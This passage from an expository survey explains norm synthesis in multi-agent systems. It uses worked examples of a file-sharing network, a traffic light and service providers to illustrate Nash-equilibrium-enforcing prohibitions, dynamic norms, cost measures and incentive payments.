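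The junction experiment gives some idea of how a threshold might behave. In the game with two cars and no traffic behind, "give way to the right" remains evolutionarily stable for any reward for stopping between 0 and 1, so drivers' attitudes to waiting could change a great deal without upsetting the norm. But if the drivers behind become unwilling to stop, the norm can fail even if the preferences of the drivers at the junction stay the same. New norms then take time to become established, 54 rounds on average in the main experiment. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that norms that adapt too slowly lose their relevance, and that norms that change too quickly leave members unable to coordinate.

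## A file-sharing network: prohibitions that create or remove Nash equilibria

The junction program could find only norms that suited the drivers, so it could not help a designer with a different objective. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) starts from the designer's objective and looks for actions to disable so that the system's Nash equilibria satisfy that objective.

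The agents have goal preferences, stated as temporal logic formulas. Each agent controls some true-or-false variables and uses a command to set them in every round. A norm is a finite-state machine that reads the variables after each round and lists the commands that agents may not use in the next one. The norm is dynamic because its internal state can record what has happened. It is enforced by regimentation, which makes it impossible for agents to use the prohibited commands.

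### The network and its equilibria

In Perelli's example, two agents exchange documents through a server. In each round, each agent chooses whether to upload a piece of its own documents, and the download follows automatically one round later. Let *x*₁ be true in every round when agent 1's documents are downloaded, and *x*₂ likewise for agent 2's. Each agent wants to download the other's documents infinitely often, so agent 1's goal is **GF** *x*₂ and agent 2's is **GF** *x*₁. Uploading has no downside for an agent, but it helps that agent only if it leads the other to upload.

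The designer wants to protect the server from overload, so the objective is **G** ¬(*x*₁ ∧ *x*₂), meaning that the two downloads never happen at once. Four strategy profiles show how the agents' goals can diverge from this objective. An agent that follows the copying strategy uploads only if the other agent uploaded in the previous round.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Goals met | Nash equilibrium? | Objective met? |
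|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uploads | Always uploads | Both | Yes | No |
| Never uploads | Never uploads | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Never uploads | Copies | Neither | No | Yes |
| Uploads every second round | Copies | Both | Yes | Yes |

A profile in which all agents meet their goals is always an equilibrium, because nobody can do better. The profile in which neither agent ever uploads is also an equilibrium, because an agent that starts to upload alone still receives nothing. But if one agent never uploads and the other copies its partner's behaviour, the first can get what it wants by starting to upload, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

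In the last profile, agent 1 begins in round 2, and agent 2's copying puts it exactly one round behind:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uploads | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 uploads | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Download in progress | None | None | Agent 1's | Agent 2's | Agent 1's |

A good equilibrium therefore exists without any norm, so the answer to E-Nash is yes. The answer to A-Nash is no, because "both always upload" is an equilibrium that overloads the server. The agents have no reason to avoid it, since neither minds simultaneous downloads.

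### What a norm can be asked to achieve

Perelli defines three problems of norm synthesis:

- **Existence.** Find a norm under which the game has at least one Nash equilibrium.
- **E-Nash synthesis.** Find a norm under which at least one equilibrium meets the objective.
- **A-Nash synthesis.** Find a norm under which every equilibrium meets the objective.

In the network, the empty norm, which forbids nothing, solves existence and E-Nash synthesis. For A-Nash synthesis, Perelli proposes a norm that disables agent 1's uploads in odd rounds and agent 2's in even rounds. The machine needs only two alternating states. The agents can no longer upload in the same round, so "both always upload" is impossible, but the good equilibrium in the last row of the first table remains an equilibrium.

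Every run under this norm meets the objective, whether or not the agents are in equilibrium, so the norm does not depend on their incentives. If the designer can disable only uploads, any norm that leaves both agents free to upload in some reachable round will fail. Suppose each agent follows a fixed plan that leads to such a round, uploads in it, and never uploads again, whatever the other does. Neither agent meets its goal, and neither could by deviating, because the other uploads only finitely often. These plans therefore form an equilibrium, and it contains a simultaneous download. Even a norm that stopped all uploads forever after the first simultaneous download would leave this equilibrium in place.

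The alternating norm also leaves "neither ever uploads" as an equilibrium, which satisfies the designer's formula but makes the network useless. If the designer adds the requirement that both agents' documents are sent out infinitely often, a norm that disables only uploads can't solve A-Nash synthesis, because each agent can still always decline to upload. The designer would also have to disable "do not upload" in some rounds, which would oblige agents to upload in those rounds.

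Because the agents' goals concern only what happens infinitely often, the alternating norm costs them nothing. Agents that cared about the average number of downloads would notice it, since each could now receive a download in at most every second round. (A later case puts amounts and taxes on the same network.)

The network has equilibria from the start, but some games have none. Suppose that one agent sends a message on channel *A* or channel *B*, and another agent listens on one of them. The listener wants to be on the sender's channel, and the sender wants to avoid the listener. Whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. (An agent in these models cannot choose at random. If both could toss a coin, that would be an equilibrium in ordinary game theory.)

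A norm that prohibits the listener from using *B* creates an equilibrium in which the sender uses *B*. Neither agent switches, because the sender has what it wants and the listener has no other channel to try. Who wins depends on which agent the norm restricts. If it prohibited the sender from using *B* instead, the listener would hear every message in the new equilibrium.

### A norm that leaves one strategy profile

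A norm can always produce a Nash equilibrium if the designer may disable any command. Perelli's argument starts with any run that the agents' strategies could generate. Those strategies are finite-state machines, so the run eventually loops, and a norm with finitely many states can track the current position in it. In each round, the norm disables every command except the ones that lead to the run's next state. This leaves each agent with one command per round, so only one strategy profile remains. No agent can deviate from it, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

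In the network, such a norm would make agent 1 unable to upload and agent 2 unable to refrain from uploading in odd rounds, and do the reverse in even rounds. The agents would take turns uploading because each would have only one available action per round.

The existence problem therefore always has a solution in this setting. E-Nash synthesis and A-Nash synthesis become the same problem, because the one remaining profile is the only equilibrium. Both have a solution whenever at least one run of the system meets the objective, since the designer can force that run.

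The result shows that a designer with enough control can always create an equilibrium. It is much less useful for predicting how agents will behave under a norm that leaves them a choice. A Nash equilibrium is normally informative because agents who could act differently have no reason to. Here they cannot act differently, so their goals are irrelevant and the designer doesn't need to know them. Forcing both agents never to upload would also produce an equilibrium, although neither would ever receive anything. Shoham and Tennenholtz's single-loop law leaves robots just as little choice.

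A restriction can improve an equilibrium without going so far. Oesterle and Sharon study games that agents play once, and look for a restriction that applies equally to all players and leads to the best equilibrium for the group. One of their test cases is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road lengthens every driver's journey. In the textbook version, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

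Now a link that takes no time to cross lets drivers combine the two narrow stretches. All of them do, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. A norm that forbids the link brings the journey back to 65 minutes and still leaves every driver two routes.

Even with complete control over which norm to impose, a designer can only remove possibilities. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) describe two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Each has to reach the opposite corner, and neither may stand still. In one layout, only one robot has room to move back and forth out of the other's way, and no equilibrium brings both to their goals without a crash. Any run on which both arrive safely would be an equilibrium, since both would have what they want. So no such run exists,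 and no norm can create one. In a second layout, each robot has room to move back and forth out of the other's way, and a safe equilibrium exists.

Sometimes the designer has to add an action instead. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) presents a logic with operators for both granting and removing actions. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a ring of three areas: a salon, a balcony and the room of a patient called Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way, and one of them can only go left. Going left from the salon takes them across the balcony, where the heat is bad for the tank.

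If the designer gives the second robot the ability to go right, the robots can reach Bob's room in one step. The designer can then remove the first robot's ability to go left until the tank has arrived, which keeps the tank off the balcony. Without the new ability, the same prohibition would leave the first robot able to go only right and the second only left, and the tank would never move.

Some models limit which actions a norm can remove. In the logic of Galimullin and colleagues, an agent keeps all its actions if a norm would otherwise remove every one of them. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, by Alechina, Logan and Perelli, goes further and assumes that every agent always has the option of doing nothing and that no norm may forbid it.

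Under that assumption, a norm can still always create an equilibrium by forbidding everything except doing nothing, but it can no longer force whichever run the designer chooses. If "do not upload" counts as doing nothing, no norm can rule out the profile in which neither agent ever uploads.

### The norm as an extra player

A designer can usually disable only some commands. The others may be impossible or too expensive to block (a later case covers costs). The single-profile argument then fails, because agents may still have choices that the norm cannot remove. Perelli solves this restricted problem by turning the norm into another player.

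Each round of the new game has two steps. First, the extra player chooses which of the permitted commands to disable. Then the original agents see that choice and choose from the remaining commands. If the designer can disable only the two uploads, the extra player has four options each round: disable neither, agent 1's, agent 2's or both. The alternating norm corresponds to the strategy of disabling agent 1's upload in the first round, agent 2's in the second, and continuing to alternate forever.

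A round now takes two steps, so the goals have to be adjusted. Perelli adds a variable *r* that is true in the agents' steps and false in the norm's, and rewrites each formula to refer only to the agents' steps. For example, **X** *p* ("*p* holds in the next state") becomes **XX** *p*, and the objective **G** ¬(*x*₁ ∧ *x*₂) becomes **G**(*r* → ¬(*x*₁ ∧ *x*₂)). The rewritten formula is true of the longer run exactly when the original formula is true of the original run.

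Norms now correspond one-to-one with the extra player's strategies. The designer asks whether the extra player has a strategy under which some equilibrium, or every equilibrium, among the original agents meets the objective. When testing for equilibrium, Perelli keeps the extra player's strategy fixed and lets only the original agents deviate. This suits a designer who announces a rule and keeps to it.

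*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced this problem as a way to build a system whose environment consists of agents with their own objectives. In its version, which is cooperative, the designer can suggest a strategy to each agent, and the agents follow the suggestions if none of them gains by deviating. Perelli uses this version to solve the existence and E-Nash synthesis problems. A-Nash synthesis needs the non-cooperative version, in which the designer cannot suggest strategies.

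### How hard the search is

The cost of finding a norm depends heavily on how much the designer may disable:

| Problem | Any command | Only certain commands |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Always solvable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Nash synthesis | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| A-Nash synthesis | PSPACE-complete | In 3EXPTIME, probably in 2EXPTIME |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A designer with full control only has to find one run that meets the objective, and can ignore the agents' goals.

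A problem in 2EXPTIME may need doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for an input of size *n*. Each extra unit of input squares that number, from about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5 to about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. The existence problem is this hard even without norms. If the designer can disable nothing, it amounts to deciding whether the original game has a Nash equilibrium, which is 2EXPTIME-complete for goals of this kind.

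Gutierrez and colleagues describe a method for answering that question which shows where the time goes:

1. **Translate the goals.** The method turns each agent's formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run and determines whether the formula is true. This machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.
2. **Guess the winners.** It goes through every possible set of agents that meet their goals. With *n* agents, there are 2ⁿ sets.
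3. **Check the losers.** For each agent outside the set, it finds the states from which the others can jointly keep that agent from its goal, and deletes every move that would give it a way to escape.
4. **Look for a run.** If the remaining game contains a run on which all the chosen winners meet their goals, an equilibrium exists.

Their program, EVE, carries out these steps. It can also check whether a formula holds in some or every equilibrium. A designer could therefore test a candidate norm by adding it to the model as another component, although Perelli leaves automating the search for a norm to future work.

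Perelli's bound for A-Nash synthesis is one exponential higher because it relies on the best method then known for the non-cooperative problem. In *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, Kupferman and Shenwald have since shown that this problem can be solved in doubly exponential time for any number of agents acting simultaneously. The improvement should carry over to norms through Perelli's reduction, which would make A-Nash synthesis about as hard as E-Nash synthesis.

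They also separate the influence of each part of the input. In the cooperative problem, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and exponentially with the length of the designer's objective, but doubly exponentially with the length of the other agents' goals. A designer can therefore afford a complicated objective more easily than agents with complicated goals. (A system with *v* variables can have 2ᵛ states, so its size still matters.)

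A norm's objective can also be that a Nash equilibrium exists. Alechina and colleagues use a logic that can express this condition for agents with goals: the agents have a joint strategy under which no agent that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own strategy. A method that finds norms for objectives in this logic therefore also finds norms under which an equilibrium exists.

All these results assume that every agent sees the whole state of the system. Gutierrez and colleagues show that with more than two agents and incomplete information, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a Nash equilibrium exists. By contrast, Galimullin and colleagues show that deciding whether granting or removing a limited set of actions achieves an objective is only NP-complete. However, their objectives concern what groups of agents can bring about and do not test for equilibrium.

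### A prohibition that removes a punishment

The third step of the method above shows that many equilibria depend on threats. According to *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020), a profile is a Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every agent that misses its goal, the other agents' strategies keep it from that goal whatever it does. Those strategies are a punishment that the agents may never have to carry out. A norm can therefore change which profiles are stable by disabling an action that nobody ever takes.

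For example, in an invented variant of the file-sharing network, agent 2 still wants to receive agent 1's documents infinitely often, but agent 1 is now a free rider. It wants to receive agent 2's documents infinitely often and eventually stop uploading for good. Its goal is **GF** *x*₂ ∧ **FG** ¬*u*, where *u* means that agent 1 uploads. The designer wants both agents' documents to be sent infinitely often and no longer objects to simultaneous downloads.

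Suppose there is no norm, agent 1 always uploads, and agent 2 copies what agent 1 did in the previous round. Agent 2 meets its goal, but agent 1 misses its own because it never stops uploading. If agent 1 stopped, agent 2 would stop one round later, and agent 1 would miss the other half of its goal. Agent 1 therefore cannot gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it meets the designer's objective.

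Now suppose the designer tries to guarantee the supply of documents and forbids agent 2 to skip an upload. The norm requires only what agent 2 was already doing from round 2 onwards, but it removes the threat:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 copies | Agent 2 has to upload in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Always upload | Agent 1 misses its goal | Agent 1 misses its goal |
| Stop uploading for good | Agent 1 misses its goal | Agent 1 meets its goal |

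Under the norm, agent 1 can guarantee that it meets its goal, so it does so in every equilibrium. It therefore stops uploading at some point in each one, and the designer's objective fails. The norm changes the answer to E-Nash from yes to no. The same would happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the operator of the link capped only one agent's sending rate. The other agent could then defect forever without retaliation and average 5 instead of 3.

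The designer can repair the norm by forbidding both agents to skip an upload, but this leaves a single strategy profile and no autonomy. The designer can instead forbid only agent 2 to skip, and only in rounds that follow an upload by agent 1. When agent 1 skips an upload, agent 2 may then still skip the next one in response, so the original equilibrium survives. This second norm restricts the agents less, but the designer has to know which actions serve as punishments, and that depends on the agents' goals.

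A prohibition can also remove every equilibrium. If the sender in the earlier example can encrypt its message, the listener can't read it on either channel, so any profile in which the sender encrypts is a Nash equilibrium. A norm against encryption restores the original game, in which either the sender or the listener always wants to switch channels.

The answer to A-Nash is then trivially yes, so under Perelli's definition of A-Nash synthesis, the norm against encryption would count as a solution for any objective, even one that no run could meet. Kupferman and Shenwald point out the same gap in earlier definitions of the non-cooperative problem, and their own definition requires at least one equilibrium to exist. They add that agents who keep switching to better strategies may still never reach an equilibrium.

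## A traffic light: norms with memory and what they cost

Perelli's norm for the file-sharing network blocks one agent's uploads in odd rounds and the other's in even rounds, like a traffic light that stops one road and then the other. In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, Alechina and colleagues use a traffic light as their main example of a dynamic norm and also ask what a norm costs.

### Two drivers and a light

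Agent 1 drives between north and south, and agent 2 between east and west. In each round an agent either goes, which takes it across the junction, or stays. If both go at once, they crash. The norm has two states, which alternate every round whatever the agents do. In one state agent 2 may not go, and in the other agent 1 may not. The norm works by regimentation, meaning that an agent cannot take a forbidden action.

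If agent 1 goes whenever it can and agent 2 never goes, the run begins like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norm blocks | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Agent 1's position | North | South | South | North |
| Agent 2's position | East | East | East | East |
| Agent 1's action | Goes | Stays | Goes | Stays |

The light changes even though agent 2 doesn't use its turns, so agent 1 can cross in every second round without a crash, whatever agent 2 does. Without the norm, agent 1 has no such guarantee, because agent 2 might go at the same time.

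A norm without memory, known as a static norm, forbids the same actions whenever the agents are in the same positions. No static norm can give both drivers this guarantee. At the start, agent 1 can be sure of crossing safely only if the norm blocks agent 2, and agent 2 only if the norm blocks agent 1. A static norm cannot do one now and the other later. If it blocks agent 2 and agent 1 stays put, the positions never change and agent 2 waits for ever. (If each driver always used its turn, a static norm could alternate, because the positions would show whose turn came next.)

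### Queues, ambulances and rest

Huang, Ruan and colleagues introduced the idea of a norm with its own changing state in *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016). They point out that a society has different norms in peace and in war, and that a computer system may need different ones under attack.

Their proof that some objectives require memory uses a producer that can supply one item at a time and two consumers that both want it. Each consumer orders again as soon as it has received its item. The designer wants every open order to remain possible to fill, and also wants every order to be filled eventually. When both consumers have an open order, a static norm has three options:

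- It forbids the producer to serve consumer 1, who then never receives anything.
- It forbids the producer to serve consumer 2, with the same result for consumer 2.
- It forbids neither, and the producer may serve the same consumer every time.

A dynamic norm can use a counter to give the consumers turns, or keep a queue in order of arrival. Either way, the producer eventually fills every order.

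Memory makes norms harder to find. Deciding whether a suitable dynamic norm exists is EXPTIME-complete for objectives in CTL, the logic of the resource game, whereas the corresponding problem for Shoham and Tennenholtz's static laws is NP-complete. The norm may also need exponentially many states. Newcomers may struggle to recognise it because the same action in the same situation may be legal today and illegal tomorrow, a difficulty that a real traffic light avoids by displaying its state. Huang and colleagues show that a computer can check in polynomial time whether every newcomer will eventually recognise the norm, however it behaves. Deciding whether a newcomer could recognise it by choosing its actions cleverly is PSPACE-complete.

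In 2022 Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, moved on to objectives about what groups of agents can or cannot bring about. They state these in ATL\*, a more expressive version of the logic ATL that van der Hoek and colleagues used for social laws. They assume nothing about the agents' goals, because the agents in an open system come from different developers. Two kinds of objective matter most:

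- **Strategic permission.** A group must be able to bring something about. For example, ambulances must be able to park in their own bays. A norm achieves this by forbidding everyone else to park there.
- **Strategic prohibition.** A group must not be able to bring something about. For example, a set of young offenders must not be able to hold a road race. A ban on fast driving for everybody would achieve this but would also slow the ambulances down, so a better norm binds only the offenders.

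In the running example, agent 2 can ask agent 1 for work or wait, and agent 1 can only wait. A request gives agent 1 work in the next round, and if both wait, agent 1 rests. The designer wants two rounds of rest after every round of work. A static norm that permanently bans requests would meet this objective, but no work would ever get done. Memory makes a milder norm possible, which counts rounds and blocks requests for just two rounds after each one, so agent 2 may still ask in every third round.

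### Saying that an equilibrium exists

ATL\* cannot express that a game has a Nash equilibrium. In an ATL\* formula, an agent's strategy must succeed whatever the other agents do, even if an earlier part of the formula has already fixed their strategies. But whether a game is in equilibrium depends on what each agent could achieve while the others keep their strategies.

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* therefore uses a version of the logic with strategy contexts, in which strategies stay fixed until the formula replaces or releases them. A formula can then fix a strategy for every agent and state that if an agent misses its goal, it could not have reached it by changing only its own strategy. The designer has to know the agents' goals, which was unnecessary for the parking bays and the road race.

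### How the search works

Like Perelli, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues turn the norm into an extra player. Their method has five steps:

1. Combine all the existing norms into one.
2. Add the extra player, whose move in each round is a set of actions to block.
3. Write this move into the next state of the system, where the agents can choose only from the actions that remain.
4. Put "the extra player has a strategy under which" in front of the objective, and run a model checker on the result.
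5. If the answer is yes, convert the strategy that the checker found back into a norm.

The fourth step takes nearly all the running time. Each switch in the formula between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" adds an exponential to that time.

The permission for ambulances requires that there is a norm and a strategy for the ambulances such that, for every behaviour of the other agents, the ambulances can park. This condition switches once, from "there is" to "for every", and finding a norm takes doubly exponential time. The prohibition on racing requires that there is a norm such that, for every strategy of the offenders, there is some behaviour of the others that prevents the race. This condition switches twice, and finding a norm takes triply exponential time. If the prohibition covers every agent, nobody is left to respond, so the second switch disappears and the time is doubly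 exponential again.

With an input of only size 3, a doubly exponential bound is 2⁸ = 256 steps, while a triply exponential one is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. These are worst-case bounds, but Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on them in general.

### Revising the norms already in force

A new norm can defeat an old objective. If a town blocks all vehicles from going above 20 miles per hour, its ambulances can't go faster either. The designer can prevent this by adding the old objectives to the new one before searching for a norm.

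Adding another norm cannot repair the damage, because norms only take actions away. Agents regain an ability lost to a norm only if the designer removes that norm. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues solve this problem by checking every set of norms that the designer might remove, which means 1,024 sets for ten norms. Their method takes time exponential in the number of norms and doubly exponential in the length of the objective.

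Revisions without memory, such as the limited grants and removals of actions that Galimullin and colleagues study, are cheaper to find.

### Paying to block an action

So far every suitable norm has counted as equally good. Perelli was the first to add costs to the synthesis of dynamic norms, and he did so in two ways.

With a one-off cost, the designer pays once to be able to block a command as often as necessary. The method tries sets of commands in order of total cost and stops at the first that allows a suitable norm. In the file-sharing network, suppose a switch for each agent's uploads costs 1 and the designer wants no equilibrium with simultaneous downloads. The cheapest suitable norm uses only one switch, for agent 1's uploads. Because agent 2 can still upload in any round, this norm has to block agent 1's uploads for ever, so agent 2 never receives a document. The alternating norm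 costs 2 and lets both agents reach their goals.

With an iterated cost, blocking uses energy every time. A generator adds a fixed amount to a reserve in each round, up to some capacity, and the norm must use less than the reserve contains. Suppose the generator adds 1 unit per round and blocking a driver uses 2. The reserve starts at 0 and reaches 3 in round 4, when the norm can first block a driver. After that it can block one only every second round, which is not often enough for a traffic light. Even with a powerful generator, the norm could not block anyone in the first round, because the reserve starts empty.

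With either kind of cost, Perelli's complexity bounds are the same as when the designer can disable only certain commands.

### Maximum and average cost

Alechina and colleagues attach a cost to each ban on one agent's action, and then let the designer choose how to combine the bans in force at the same time. For example, suppose norm X blocks two of agent 1's actions, at costs of 3 and 2, and one of agent 2's, at a cost of 4. Norm Y blocks two of agent 1's actions, at a cost of 3 each. The better norm depends on the measure:

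| Measure | Norm X | Norm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of all bans | 9 | 6 |
| Heaviest burden on one agent | 5 | 6 |
| Most expensive single ban | 4 | 3 |

The total and the most expensive ban favour Y, while a designer who wants to spread the burden would choose X.

The designer also has to combine costs over time. The maximum cost per step is the cost of the most expensive set of bans the norm ever imposes. The average cost per step is the long-run mean, calculated like a mean payoff. Alechina and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short pandemic lockdown, which has a high maximum cost because it restricts individual liberty but a low average cost to the economy.

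As an example with invented numbers, suppose a four-week lockdown every year costs 100 a week while it lasts, and milder restrictions all year round cost 10 a week. The lockdown has a maximum weekly cost of 100 and an average of 400/52, or about 7.7. The milder restrictions have a maximum and an average of 10. If both control the disease, minimising the maximum cost means choosing the milder restrictions, while minimising the average means choosing the lockdown. The lockdown has to recur in this example because a single one would have an average cost of 0 over an infinite run.

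**Bounding the maximum** cost is no harder than finding any norm at all. The method stays the same, except that the designer sets a limit *m* and the extra player may use only sets of bans that cost at most *m*. If extra bans never lower the cost, the designer can find the smallest workable *m* by binary search, which takes about ten runs when the most restrictive norm costs 1,000.

At the crossing, suppose each ban costs 1 and the objective is that agent 1 can keep crossing safely. The traffic light has a maximum cost of 1. No norm has a lower maximum, because a norm that never blocks anyone can't guarantee agent 1 a safe crossing. A permanent ban on agent 2 also costs 1. If agent 1 is an ambulance and blocking it costs 100, the traffic light's maximum rises to 100 while the permanent ban still costs 1. Minimising the cost then means that agent 2 never crosses, unless the objective also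 protects agent 2.

### Why the cheapest average may not exist

The average behaves differently, as Alechina and colleagues show with a game that has two states, one where a fact *p* is false and one where it is true. When *p* is false, agent 2 chooses between *a*, which makes *p* true in the next round, and *b*, which changes nothing. When *p* is true, the system always returns to the state where it is false. The objective is that *p* holds infinitely often, whatever the agents do.

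If agent 2 always chooses *b*, *p* never becomes true, so the norm has to block *b* repeatedly, at a cost of 1 each time. A norm with *n* states can count to *n* and block *b* once every *n* rounds, for an average cost of 1/*n*, so adding a state always lowers the average cost.

No finite norm reaches an average of 0. Suppose agent 2 chooses *b* whenever it can. A norm with *n* states and a game with two states have 2*n* combined states, so the run must start repeating within 2*n* rounds. The repeating part must include *p*, and therefore at least one ban, so the average is at least 1/(2*n*).

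A norm with infinite memory could do it by blocking *b* in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It would impose only ten bans in the first 1,024 rounds, and its average would keep falling towards 0. But it would have to count ever longer gaps, which no finite machine can do.

The crossing has the same problem if the ambulance costs 100 to block and agent 2 costs 1. Suppose the designer wants to make crashes impossible and let both drivers keep crossing. The norm then has to block at least one driver in every round, and it has to block the ambulance infinitely often to let agent 2 through. If it blocks the ambulance once per cycle and agent 2 in all the other rounds, a longer cycle is always cheaper:

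| Rounds per cycle | Average cost in the two-state game | Average cost at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.099 |

Near-optimal norms do exist for some objectives. Alechina and colleagues prove that for any ε above 0, and any objective of the form "this group can bring about this temporal formula", there is a finite norm whose average cost is within ε of the best possible. The proof doesn't cover objectives that put one claim about strategies inside another, such as the existence of a Nash equilibrium. The average cost is the one that results when the group in the objective acts to keep the cost low and everyone else acts to raise it.

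A norm close to the optimum may be useless in practice. If a cycle has 1,000 rounds, agent 2 can cross only once per cycle, yet the objective still holds because "infinitely often" sets no deadline. If the designer instead requires a turn for agent 2 in every ten rounds, the best cycle has ten rounds and an average cost of 10.9, which a finite norm can achieve. So a designer who cares about average cost should put deadlines in the objective.

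### Whose cost?

A norm has a cost for whoever enforces it and for the agents subject to it. As an example of enforcement costs, Alechina and colleagues mention ticket barriers, which a transport authority has to buy. They also observe that access to an open-air concert may be harder to control than access to a metro station. For agents, the cost is the value of what the norm stops them from doing, so a smoking ban has a high cost for smokers and none for non-smokers. The formal results are the same for either kind of cost, or a mixture, because the method requires only a number for each set of bans.

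The choice of norm can depend heavily on which cost the designer counts. Suppose agent 1's road already has a barrier, so that blocking agent 1 costs the enforcer 1, while blocking agent 2 requires a guard and costs 10. The agents' own losses are still 100 for the ambulance and 1 for agent 2. Three norms that prevent crashes and let both drivers cross then have these average costs:

| Norm | Enforcer's cost | Agents' cost | Sum |
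|---|---|---|---|
| Block agent 1 in nine rounds out of ten | 1.9 | 90.1 | 92 |
| Alternate | 5.5 | 50.5 | 56 |
| Block agent 2 in nine rounds out of ten | 9.1 | 10.9 | 20 |

An enforcer that considers only its own budget would hold up the ambulance most of the time, while the agents as a group would prefer the reverse. Adding the two sides' costs favors the agents' choice here, but only because their losses are larger, and it assumes that a guard's wages and an ambulance's delay can be measured in the same unit. The maximum cost per step doesn't help with this choice, since it is 10 for the enforcer and 100 for the agents under all three norms.

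These costs are also fixed in advance, so blocking an ambulance has the same cost whether or not it is carrying a patient. Alechina and colleagues leave costs that change to future work, along with norms that agents can break if they accept a sanction.

More importantly for stability, the agents in the model do not respond to their losses. Alechina and colleagues warn that users may stay away from a system whose norms make them lose too much, but leaving is not one of the actions in their game. A designer could guard against this by including a minimum benefit in the objective. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) provides a language for such requirements. In this language, a claim that a group can bring something about may also specify a mean payoff the group can guarantee.

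## Taxes and subsidies: changing payoffs to select equilibria

The norms in the last two cases block actions, which requires control over the system. A network manager often cannot change the protocols that programs use, and a broker cannot rewrite an auction house's rules, but both can offer money. Equilibrium design leaves all actions available and changes only their payoffs. The designer chooses taxes or subsidies so that some or every Nash equilibrium meets the designer's objective.

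### Promises that never fall due

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a designer that can only influence agents by promising payments for particular outcomes. The agents believe these promises. The designer cannot forbid a strategy or collect a fine.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much:

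| | Second uses fast | Second uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer wants them to use different providers. Both ways of doing so are Nash equilibria, but agents that choose at the same time may still end up at the same provider. The designer therefore promises the first agent 10 if both use the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both use the slow one:

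| | Second uses fast | Second uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First uses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast provider is now better for the first agent whatever the second does (13 against 4, and 6 against 2). The slow provider is always better for the second agent (4 against 3, and 12 against 6). The first agent therefore uses the fast provider and the second uses the slow one. This outcome triggers neither of the promised payments, so the designer pays nothing.

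A *k*-implementation is a set of promises that leads agents to the desired outcome at a cost of at most *k*, provided that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is never worse and is sometimes better. For a single outcome *z* in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)].

Here *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff, *x* ranges over its strategies, and *z*₋ᵢ means that the others keep to *z*. The formula sums the most each agent could gain by deviating alone. The cost of implementing *z* is 0 exactly when *z* is a Nash equilibrium, because only then can no agent gain by such a deviation.

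In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so the designer must pay each agent 2, or 4 in total, for mutual cooperation. The designer could promise a cooperating agent 2 if its partner also cooperates and 1.5 if its partner defects. Cooperating then ties with defecting against a cooperator (both give 5) and beats it against a defector (1.5 against 1). This is cheaper than the flat subsidy of 3, which costs 6. But because of the tie, the profiles in which one agent defects are still Nash equilibria. A designer who isn't sure that agents avoid dominated strategies should pay slightly more than 2 for mutual cooperation.

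The designer must be able to pay what it promises, even if the promise costs nothing in equilibrium. If the second agent chooses the fast provider by mistake, the designer owes the first agent 10. Agents that can share money could also exploit the promises, since together they get 16 if both use the fast provider and only 10 if they use different providers. The simple formula applies only to a single outcome, and if several are acceptable, deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard.

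### Agents that put their goal first

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that enough money can outweigh anything else an agent wants, whereas in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) assume that no amount can outweigh an agent's goal. In a Boolean game, each agent sets its own true-or-false variables once, at a cost that depends on the values it chooses, and has a goal that may involve other agents' variables. It prefers any outcome that meets its goal to any that doesn't, and considers cost only when comparing outcomes that both meet the goal or both fail to.

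In their example, agent 1 wants *q* to be true but does not control it. Agent 2 controls *q* and *r* and wants at least one of them to be true. Making *q* true costs agent 2 10, while making *r* true is free, so it chooses *r* and agent 1 misses its goal. The designer can change this with a tax on making *r* true, for example of 11:

| Agent 2 makes true | Agent 2's goal | Expense without the tax | Expense with the tax |
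|---|---|---|---|
| Only *q* | Met | 10 | 10 |
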